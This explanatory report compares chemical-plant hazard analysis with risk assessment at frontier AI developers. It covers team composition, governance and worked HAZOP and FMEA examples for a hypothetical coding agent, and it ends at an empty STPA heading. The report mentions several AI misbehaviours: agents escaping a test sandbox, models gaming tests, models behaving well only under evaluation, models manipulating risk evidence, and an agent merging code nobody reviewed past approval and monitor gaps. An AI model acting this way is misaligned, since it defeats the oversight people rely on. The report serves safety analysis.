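# Periodic risk reassessment and team-based hazard analysis for frontier AI systems

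## What a hazard analysis is and why it has to be repeated

A hazard analysis is a structured, documented search for ways a system can cause serious harm. A team works from a description of the system and lists scenarios in which something goes wrong, the safeguards already in place, the gaps those safeguards leave, and recommendations for closing the gaps. Since 1992, US law has required plants that hold dangerous chemicals to conduct such analyses. Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) now do parts of the same work.

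A hazard analysis describes the system as it was when the team examined it. The system can change afterward, for example when a chemical plant installs new pumps or a developer releases a new version of a model. An analysis is stale once its conclusions no longer hold for the system in use, even if nobody has noticed, and people may go on relying on it for years. The chemical industry therefore repeats hazard analyses periodically.

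In a simple example, a team analyzes a pump that fills a tank with flammable liquid. In one scenario, the level gauge sticks, the pump keeps running, and liquid spills over the top. The existing safeguards are a high-level alarm and an operator who can stop the pump. A team member points out that the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, so a single fault disables both. The team records this gap and recommends a second, independent sensor that shuts off the pump. A hypothetical AI case has the same form. In the scenario, a user gets help with a cyberattack by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The safeguard is a filter that screens each message separately, and the gap is that it can miss a request spread over several messages. The recommendation is to screen whole conversations.

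### Hazards, risks and test scores

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the liquid in the tank or a model's ability to find flaws in software. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits the harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition of risk from an international safety standard and applies it to AI. A safeguard can lower the risk without changing the hazard. For example, the second sensor lowers the risk even though the tank still holds the same liquid.

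A model evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance by asking it virology questions or having it try to break into a simulated network. Touzet and colleagues describe the resulting capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. If a model answers most of the virology questions correctly, whether anyone comes to harm still depends on who can use the model, what they want, whether missing knowledge was what held them back, and what other obstacles they would face in turning the answer into a weapon. Touzet and colleagues note that analyses built on capability scores often leave out the attacker's behaviour, the choice of target and the exact path to harm. The score is also a loose measure of any single capability, since one benchmark usually draws on several at once.

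European policy makes the same distinction. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's code for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes risk assessment as a multi-step process that includes model evaluations as one integral part.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at the published policies of several AI developers and found mentions of workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Developers may do more than they publish, and some policies do refer to scenarios of harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the excerpts it includes, OpenAI commits to maintaining a threat model (an account of how severe harm could come about) for each category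 of risk it tracks, and Google DeepMind says it derives its capability thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. But the policies do not describe a procedure that would give an outsider some confidence that the developer has not overlooked an important scenario.

### The US chemical rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a process hazard analysis (PHA) for every process covered by its regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, paragraph (e)). With some exceptions, the regulation covers workplaces that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases and liquids.

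The employer chooses the method. The rule names six:

- what-if questions;
- a checklist;
- the two combined;
- a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team works through the plant section by section and considers what follows if flow, pressure or temperature departs from the design;
- failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail;
- fault tree analysis, which starts from the accident and works back to its causes.

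An "appropriate equivalent methodology" is also acceptable. The contents leave less room for choice. Whatever the method, the analysis must address:

- the hazards of the process;
- any previous incident with a likely potential for catastrophe in the workplace, which takes in near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not;
- the engineering and administrative controls and how they bear on one another, including equipment that gives early warning of a release;
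- the consequences if those controls fail;
- the siting of the facility;
- human factors;
- a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects of failed controls on employees' safety and health.

The tank whose two safeguards rely on the same gauge has the third kind of problem. The problem would not show up in a list of safeguards, because each one is sound on its own.

A qualified team must do the analysis, with at least one employee who knows the particular process. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner and document how. At least every five years, a team with the same qualifications must update and revalidate the analysis so that it matches the current process. The employer must keep all analyses, revalidations and documented resolutions of recommendations for the life of the process. OSHA first proposed that employers keep only the two most recent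 analyses, but decided that this undervalued the documents because a team cannot properly revalidate an analysis without the earlier ones. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* also advise teams to write down their assumptions and keep them for the next study, when they can be checked.

### Where the rule came from

OSHA explained its reasons in the notice accompanying the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which lists five recent disasters. In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Accidents later killed 24 people at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in October 1989, 17 at Arco Chemical and 2 at BASF in July 1990, and 8 at IMC in May 1991. After Bhopal, OSHA had investigated US producers and users of the same chemical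 and concluded that its existing standards dealt mostly with routine exposure and did little to prevent large accidental releases. In 1990 Congress required OSHA to issue a standard for such releases.

OSHA chose to regulate how companies manage hazards rather than write detailed specifications for equipment. An industry consulting group had argued against specifications, quoting OSHA's own earlier finding that they tend to freeze technology. OSHA left the list of methods open-ended for the same reason, after Exxon and others warned that a closed list would shut out better techniques. The focus on management is the main reason the rule can serve as a pattern for AI, because paragraph (e) contains almost nothing about chemistry.

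Companies also objected to the draft phrase "consequence analysis" because they feared it would commit them to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates numerically how often each kind of accident will happen. OSHA replied that it had never intended this, that it lacked the data to say what a reasonable quantitative analysis would be, and that a qualitative evaluation was enough. Touzet and colleagues want more for AI, arguing that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and severity cannot support real decisions about trade-offs, although they accept descriptive ratings where precise figures are not feasible. They may be right about what a mature practice needs, but OSHA required the scenarios before good numbers were available, and the numbers for AI are poorer than those for chemicals.

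OSHA reasoned that a hazard analysis needs a team because no one person has all the knowledge to do it effectively, and people from different disciplines bring different opinions. It added that some companies deliberately include a member with no experience of the process, to get a fresh view.

OSHA thought the five-year limit reasonable because of the "long life span, without change, of many processes". It also relied on other parts of the rule to protect workers between analyses, especially management of change, the procedure a company uses to check how each proposed change would affect safety before making it. Most commenters agreed with the limit, several on the understanding that a revalidation need not be a completely new analysis.

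### The AI counterparts

No single AI document does the job of a PHA. Four kinds of document each do part of it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. Nine of their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need stronger protection. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework.

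A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model release to report the model's tests and safeguards. Each card covers one release and comes out once, though the developer may revise it.

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic report on all its covered models together, and is not tied to any release. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the reports are due every three to six months and cover every publicly deployed model and any internally used model that Anthropic judges to pose significant additional risk. The current edition of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on these reports that includes rules for outside review.

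Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, a Model Report and keep it up to date. According to the law firm BCLP, they submit it before the model reaches the market and explain in it how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks. Kennedys, another law firm, stresses that the developer must show why the risks are acceptable. Of the four documents, the Model Report is closest to a PHA because the developer has to argue from hazards and safeguards to a conclusion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

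### What differs between a plant and a model

The chemical rule requires the employer to compile written information on the process before any PHA. This information covers the toxicity and reactivity of the chemicals, the maximum inventory, the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, the piping diagrams, the materials of construction, and the design of the relief systems. Old plants often no longer have some of it, and OSHA allows the employer to develop missing technical information alongside the analysis. Because someone designed the plant, engineers can work out again what the designer knew.

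Nobody can do that for a frontier model. Developers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit the data, so they lack a complete blueprint of the model's internal logic. Touzet and colleagues adopt the description that developers "grow" the model more than they build it. Engineers do design the software around the model by hand, including the filters, access controls and monitoring, and a team can diagram those as it would diagram pipes. But the model itself, the component whose behaviour matters most, has no specification.

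Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and tests can miss things. A weak prompt or the wrong tools may leave a capability hidden, which is why seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. A model may also behave differently outside the laboratory, or when it interacts with users and other models. Unlike a chemical's flashpoint, a model's capabilities may change after they are measured, when a user finds a better way of prompting the model.

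An AI hazard analysis can also become outdated because adversaries adapt, even when the system hasn't changed, which seldom happens with a plant. OSHA wrote its rule to prevent accidental releases, and causes such as a corroding valve don't adapt to the inspection schedule. Many of the AI scenarios, however, involve a person who wants to cause harm and tries another approach when one fails. A filter that stopped nearly every attack in March may therefore stop far fewer in June, with no change to the model or the filter.

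The system being analysed also keeps changing. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported how long each model had led its capabilities index, a score computed from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 37 times within one five-year revalidation period.

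Epoch's figure treats any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would give somewhat longer leads. The figure also measures turnover across the whole industry, while a hazard analysis concerns one developer's system, so the release dates in Epoch's data are more relevant. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five successors (GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5) by late April 2026, less than nine months later. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 through 4.6 and 4.7 to 4.8 in May 2026, and released Claude Fable 5 twelve days later.

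Many of these steps are small. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 on the index, and the error ranges of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 overlap heavily. But from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 the score rose from 150 to almost 159, and the error ranges of those two models do not overlap. A team that compared each release only with the previous one might never see a reason for a new analysis, yet within a year have a model well outside what it originally analysed. The index also leaves out new tools, altered safeguards and wider access, any of which can change the risk without a new model.

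OSHA defended the five-year interval between hazard analyses on the grounds that plants change slowly and that management-of-change procedures deal with changes made between analyses. The first reason plainly doesn't apply to frontier models, which change quickly. The second could still apply, but developers would have to rely on these procedures far more than chemical plants do, and the procedures depend on developers recognising which of their many small changes matter.

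## Who is on the team and who can overrule it

A team can only find hazards that someone on it knows enough to look for, so OSHA's chemical rule regulates who takes part. The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and must include an employee who knows the particular process and a member who knows the analysis method. The rule sets no minimum team size and does not prevent one person from meeting two of these requirements.

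In the example of the tank with the sticking level gauge, an engineer can see from the drawings that the alarm relies on the same gauge. An operator might add that the night shift silences the alarm because it sounds at every delivery, which the drawings don't show. The member who knows the method makes sure the team asks about the alarm.

Workers outside the team also have rights. The employer must write a plan for employee participation, consult employees and their representatives on how it conducts the analyses, and give them access to the results. If the analysis counts the alarm as a safeguard, night-shift workers can read that and object. The employer can't withhold information from the analysts because it is a trade secret, but it may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

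The rule doesn't mention a facilitator or a scribe, but teams commonly have both. The facilitator, usually the member who knows the method, takes the team through the system in order, asks the same questions about each part, and keeps the discussion from stopping at the first plausible answer. It helps if the facilitator didn't design the system and won't have to pay for the changes. The scribe records each scenario with its causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations while the team is still in the room and can correct the wording. A note like "Check alarm" may be clear to everyone at the meeting but nearly useless to a maintenance engineer six months later, or to the team that revalidates the analysis in five years.

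The team has little formal power. The employer chooses its members and receives its recommendations. The rule does put one firm limit on the employer, who must complete the analysis and resolve or implement the recommendations before bringing any highly hazardous chemicals into a new facility.

### The equivalent team at an AI developer

At a frontier developer, the relevant knowledge is spread across several departments. The table lists a plausible team and one example of a hazard each member is well placed to notice.

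| Team member | What they know | What the team could miss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Training and post-training engineers | What the training rewarded, and which versions of the model exist | Training rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, so it learned to exploit flaws in them |
| People who run the deployed product | Which tools, customers and settings are in use | A large customer has an exemption from a filter that the analysis counts as a safeguard |
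| Safeguards staff | How the filters and monitors work, and how they fail | Two filters learned from the same examples and miss the same attacks |
| Security staff | Who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | A thief runs a stolen copy with no filters at all |
| Biology and cyber specialists | Which steps of an attack are hard in practice | An answer that looks like routine laboratory advice supplies the step at which attackers usually fail |
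| Evaluators | What each test measured, and what went wrong in it | A low score came from a broken tool, and the team reads it as a lack of ability |
| Facilitator | The analysis method | The team spends its time on familiar scenarios and never reaches the others |

Some hazards only show up when two team members compare what they know. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that a developer should not rely on sandboxing alone (running the model in a closed-off environment) to contain highly capable models. To judge whether a sandbox will hold, a team needs someone who knows what it blocks and someone who knows what the model can do, and these are often different people. A hazard analysis is meant to bring such questions to both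 of them, though nobody can say whether a meeting between them would have prevented the break-in.

An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code contains the nearest thing to a staffing rule for AI. Signatories must ensure that their model evaluation teams combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three signs of a qualified evaluator: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed an established evaluation method for that risk, or three years' work in the field.

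The evaluators must also get the resources they need. Depending on the risk, these can include access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, past evaluation results and information about the training data. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. According to the appendix, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

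This covers the evaluators and subject specialists in the table, but it doesn't call for anyone who runs the deployed product or is trained in a hazard analysis method. That is understandable in an appendix about testing, but a developer could follow it exactly and still have nobody on the team who knows about the customer with the exemption.

Secrecy is a harder problem at an AI developer than at a plant, because there are good safety reasons for it. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers use strong internal compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring to stop even privileged insiders from misusing them. These measures tend to keep analysts from seeing the whole system. Anthropic partly addresses this by sharing the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Most of these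 people only read the report and don't work on the analysis, but like the night shift at the plant, they may know that something in it is wrong.

### Who makes the decision at each developer

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company will usually ask trusted outside experts to comment too. The report and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models.

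The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both receive the report and the internal comments, so they can see what the critics thought.

The one exception is when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that the developer's model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. This seems the right place for an extra check. The argument can be correct, but every developer can make it at once, and a company under pressure to release will find it very convenient.

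The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. These duties conflict, and the policy only partly addresses this. Staff can report anonymously or go to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

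METR's December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks quotes OpenAI's rule that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model for each category of risk. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that contains this rule.

By November, OpenAI was describing three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording leaves open which decisions must go to the group and what happens if the group objects but the executives want to proceed.

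OpenAI also wants to make some of these decisions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this at the time. If the framework becomes binding, someone will need the authority to stop a training run that has already cost a great deal of money.

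METR compared the policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and found accountability measures in all of them. But METR counts stated intentions to set up internal and external oversight, so a developer can qualify without giving any reviewer the power to stop a release. In an excerpt from Amazon's framework, the development team applies the safeguards when a model crosses a critical threshold. A development team knows its system best, but the safeguards may delay its own launch.

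### Separating the roles under the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the EU Code addresses this conflict by dividing the work into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research, product or other core activities manage the risks that those activities create.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, which includes conducting risk assessments.
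- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board, or another independent body, on whether the whole arrangement is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The Code bars the executive responsible for support and monitoring from also running research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. Otherwise, a head of product who supervised the risk assessment would be checking the case for their own launch. The head of product can still take part in safety decisions, and should, because that person controls the budget and the schedule.

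Signatories must define and allocate the four responsibilities, but they may do so in a way that suits their structure. The detailed arrangement, including the bar, is a safe harbour, which means the European Commission presumes that a company that follows it has met the requirement. A company could allocate the roles differently and argue that its version works equally well. Smaller companies need only one individual in the executive management tasked with support and monitoring.

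Unlike the EU model, Anthropic's description of the Responsible Scaling Officer does not bar the officer from holding a research or product role. The officer shares the final decision with the CEO, who is responsible for the company's commercial success. The EU model offers more separation on paper, but how much difference this makes depends on whether the risk executive can actually delay a launch. Commitment 8 doesn't expressly grant a veto.

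### Reviewers from outside

An outside reviewer doesn't work for the executives who make the decision. Anthropic's policy sets three kinds of criteria for the people who review its Risk Reports:

- They need significant expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They should understand how evaluations can mislead, for instance because a model behaves well only while it is under test.
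- They need reasons to be candid. A team shouldn't qualify if its revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.
- They must have no conflict of interest. The organisation may hold no financial stake in Anthropic. The same goes for the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the reporting chain, who also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.

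Anthropic consults its board when choosing reviewers and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for the choice. The reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Under the EU Code, outside evaluators test the model itself and don't necessarily judge the whole argument about risk. They need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, and procedures for keeping information secure. They must also not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. This independence requirement is stricter than Anthropic's wording, which rules out only a reviewer who depends "entirely" on such companies. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It may also do so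 if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The company or its trust judges whether each condition is met. The trust can request a review at any other time, which is a useful safeguard if it is willing to do so.

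*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the "highly capable" threshold, based on its rate of progress and the future models it expected. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the duty to obtain a review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so on a narrow reading, Anthropic could have met it as a company without having to obtain a review. A clearer policy would require a review as soon as either the company or one of its models was determined to meet the threshold.

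By then Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and, for one of its two reports, analysed data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, which looks short for work of this depth.

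METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. It also depends on developers to keep inviting it, and a developer that disliked a review could choose not to ask for another. A ban on financial interests doesn't address this dependence. The EU Code's requirement to use outside evaluators reduces it somewhat, but the developer still chooses which ones.

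Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He also acknowledged, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing other developers how to speed up. The arrangement resembles the chemical rule on trade secrets, under which the analysts see everything they need and keep it confidential. But a plant's employees, who are the people most exposed to an accident, can also read the analysis, while most of the people exposed to an AI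 accident have only the redacted version.

METR's review also covered one section of the report. Anthropic's policy allows the company to divide a report among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This is a sensible use of specialists, but a hazard that runs across two sections may have no outside reviewer who assesses it as a whole. For example, one reviewer might judge the risk of sabotage by a model while another judges how far models have automated research, even though the risk of sabotage depends partly on how much of the research the models do.

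### How far teams disagree

If people from different disciplines notice different things, a team's conclusions will depend partly on who its members are. The European ASSURANCE benchmark measured this directly by having several teams analyse the same ammonia storage facility independently. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely. One team's estimate is therefore less certain than it looks, but its analysis can still be useful, because a team can be right about how an accident could happen and badly wrong about how often.

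Anthropic and METR both judged that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but they differed on whether those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thought it plausible that they had. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement and uncertainty within METR, although the group as a whole believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled in a year.

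Anthropic's statement to investors came five days after METR's review and was based on expected progress, so it doesn't show who was right about July. The disagreement still matters in practice because thresholds determine which safeguards and reviews a developer must put in place. Two competent groups can agree that the present danger is low and still disagree about whether stronger measures are required.

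One case can't show how often this happens, and it probably understates how much independent teams would differ, because METR started from Anthropic's report and data. Such a reviewer can test the reasoning about each listed hazard but is less likely to notice one that the developer left out. To find missing hazards, a second team would have to build its own list before seeing the developer's. Mylius found no systematic method in developers' published policies for identifying hazards, so a missing hazard is at least as serious a worry as a wrong estimate. A developer could feasibly use a second team this way for one or two of its gravest risks, keeping every hazard that either team found and publishing both sets of estimates.

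### Groupthink, fatigue and commercial pressure

People who work together tend to share assumptions, and junior members may not contradict a senior engineer who says a failure can't happen. A facilitator can reduce both problems by asking everyone to write down scenarios alone before the discussion starts, and by hearing from the most senior person last. Some chemical companies deliberately include someone new to the system, who may ask about things that everyone else takes for granted.

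The EU Code addresses the problem through company culture. The signs it gives of a healthy culture include clear challenges to decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The surveys are a good idea because they can show that staff are keeping quiet about concerns when managers would otherwise assume they agree.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of risks from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. A model doesn't get tired or have a boss to please, so it may well raise points that the staff missed, but here Claude is reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Anthropic recognises in its policy that as models take over more of the analysis behind risk assessments, developers will have to consider that models may have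 manipulated the evidence. A reasonable rule would let a model's comments add hazards to the list but not remove them.

Fatigue is a familiar problem in hazard studies of chemical plants. Working through a large plant section by section can take weeks of meetings, and the last sections may get less attention than the first. Shorter sessions and starting with the most dangerous parts both help. At an AI developer, fatigue comes more from repetition. After GPT-5, OpenAI released a new model about every seven weeks. The 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for an evaluation would take up four of those weeks, before anyone had discussed the results. The same few biology and cyber specialists would then have to start again on the next model. A developer releasing models this often needs either more specialists or a defensible way to decide which releases don't need the full team.

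Commercial pressure is the hardest of the three to deal with because it comes through the people the team reports to. When METR published its findings, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month in what could have been the largest share offering ever. Nothing suggests that the planned offering changed the company's risk assessment, but it made any alarming conclusion more damaging to the company.

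The remedies mostly protect individuals. The EU Code lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for staff who assess risk, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities. Anthropic commits to protecting people who report breaches of its policy and to updating its board on these reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

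Executives can also decide against their own commercial interest. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions are to the executives' credit, but under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also decide to resume releases. They need the approval of the board and the trust only if their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

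## How a team works through the analysis

A hazard analysis team needs a method, a fixed way of going through the system, so that finding a hazard doesn't depend on someone happening to think of it. The chemical rule lets employers choose among several methods. The choice affects which hazards a team is likely to find, because each method directs the team's attention to different features of the system.

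In a hypothetical case, an AI company uses a coding agent, a model that writes software and runs commands by itself, to help build its products and research tools. Until now the agent has worked offline, and an engineer has merged its code into the main codebase that the company runs. The company now wants to give the agent network access and let it merge code itself.

### Drawing the system

The team starts with a diagram. People and machines are boxes, and the information that passes between them is arrows. For this agent, eight flows matter:

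1. A developer gives the agent a task.
2. The agent reads existing code and documents.
3. The agent exchanges data with outside websites through a gateway, which lets through only sites on an approved list.
4. The agent sends new code to an automated test system and gets the results back.
5. For sensitive changes, the agent asks an engineer for approval, attaching the code and its own explanation of it.
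6. The agent merges the code.
7. A monitor reads the log of each session after the session ends, and sends alerts to the safety team.
8. The safety team sets the agent's permissions and can order it to stop.

A change is sensitive if it affects logins, the monitor or the company's training runs. The agent can merge anything else that passes the tests.

The team may find problems while still drawing the diagram. A developer might mention that some colleagues run the agent under their own accounts, which gives it undocumented access. If nobody mentions this, the team will analyse a system that differs from the one the company uses.

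### HAZOP

A HAZOP team takes one flow at a time and writes down what the designers intended. It then goes through a list of guide words, each suggesting a way the flow could depart from that intention. In a chemical plant, "more" might mean that a pump sends too much liquid into a tank. Rausand (2005) notes that engineers have since extended the method from chemical plants to complex operations and software.

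Take the fifth flow, the request for approval. The intention is that an engineer who understands the code sees the exact change, with enough time to read it, before the agent merges it. Four guide words give these worksheet rows:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No** request: the agent merges a sensitive change without asking | The company defines "sensitive" by folder, and the agent put login code in a new folder | No engineer sees the change | Automated tests, which check that logins work but not who can log in | Treat every new folder as sensitive until an engineer has classified it |
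| **More** requests: 200 a day instead of 20 | Several departments start using agents in the same week | Engineers approve changes after a glance | None | Limit how many requests each engineer gets per day, and hold the rest |
| **Late** request: it reaches the engineer after the merge | The approval service lets a change through if nobody answers within an hour | Faulty code runs until someone notices | The monitor, which reads the session only after it ends | Block the merge if nobody answers |
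| **Other than** the right request: the engineer approves one version and the agent merges another | The agent fixes a failing test after getting approval | Code that nobody reviewed runs with an approval attached | None | Tie the approval to the exact text of the code, so that any edit cancels it |

The last row doesn't require a malicious agent. The agent fixed a test, as a conscientious programmer might, and the approval no longer matched the code. The team should also not list "engineer reviews the code" as a safeguard, because that review is what went wrong in all four rows. Listing it would repeat the mistake of the tank alarm that took its reading from the faulty gauge.

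The recommendations can affect one another. A daily limit on requests creates a queue, and under the old one-hour rule a queue would let more unreviewed code into the codebase. The company therefore has to block unanswered merges before it introduces the limit. A team that fills in the rows without reading them together could easily make things worse.

The seven standard guide words plus "late" make eight, and applying each to eight flows gives 64 combinations to discuss. At ten minutes each, the HAZOP would take nearly eleven hours. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend sessions of no more than half a day, so the team would need about three sessions. That is not much time for a change of this size, though a real diagram would probably have many more flows.

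Pasman and Rogers also report that analysts recognised early that HAZOP handles human error and organisational failure poorly. In the "more" row, for example, the team can see that engineers would be overwhelmed, but no guide word prompts it to ask who decides how many engineers do reviews, or whether that person would hear about the backlog.

### FMEA and its scores

An FMEA team works through the parts of the system instead of the flows, listing the ways each part can fail. For example, the gateway's list of approved sites could stop updating. If security staff then remove a file-sharing site from the list, the agent can still reach it and could upload the company's code there.

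The team then gives the failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the result would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how hard it would be to notice. If the team chooses 8, 4 and 7, the risk priority number is their product, 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. The team recommends an hourly check that compares the gateway's list with the official one. This lowers the detection score to 3 and the risk priority number to 8 × 4 × 3 = 96.

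The failure is as severe and as frequent as before, even though the score has fallen by more than half. The company only notices it sooner. If uploading the code takes two minutes, an hourly check will usually find the problem after the upload has finished. Detection reduces harm only if it leaves enough time to act, and the score doesn't measure that time.

Multiplying the scores also causes trouble of its own. Compare two failures:

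- The agent gets access to the company's backups and deletes them. This is disastrous but rare, and people would notice at once: 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.
- The agent puts the wrong date on internal documents. This is trivial, but it happens fairly often and takes a while to notice: 2 × 5 × 4 = 40.

Multiplying the scores can give the same priority to failures that no sensible company would rank equally. The scores only show order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense if it is.

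Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe more oddities in the arithmetic. The products range from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, and 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. Small disagreements can also have large effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.

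A team can avoid the worst errors by first reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however low the product of its scores. The products can still help sort the rest, as long as nobody treats a drop from 224 to 96 as a measurement of risk.

FMEA is useful because it makes a team look at dull components. For example, the disk that stores the agent's logs might fill up, so that the monitor reads an empty file and reports no problems. An FMEA team has to consider how the disk itself could fail. A HAZOP team could find this problem under "no log", but it could also write "monitor fails" and move on without considering the disk.

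Analyzing how each part could fail can miss harm that occurs when every part works as designed. For example, if an agent merges code within seconds but the monitor reads the log only after the session, harmful code can run for hours without either one failing.

### STPA

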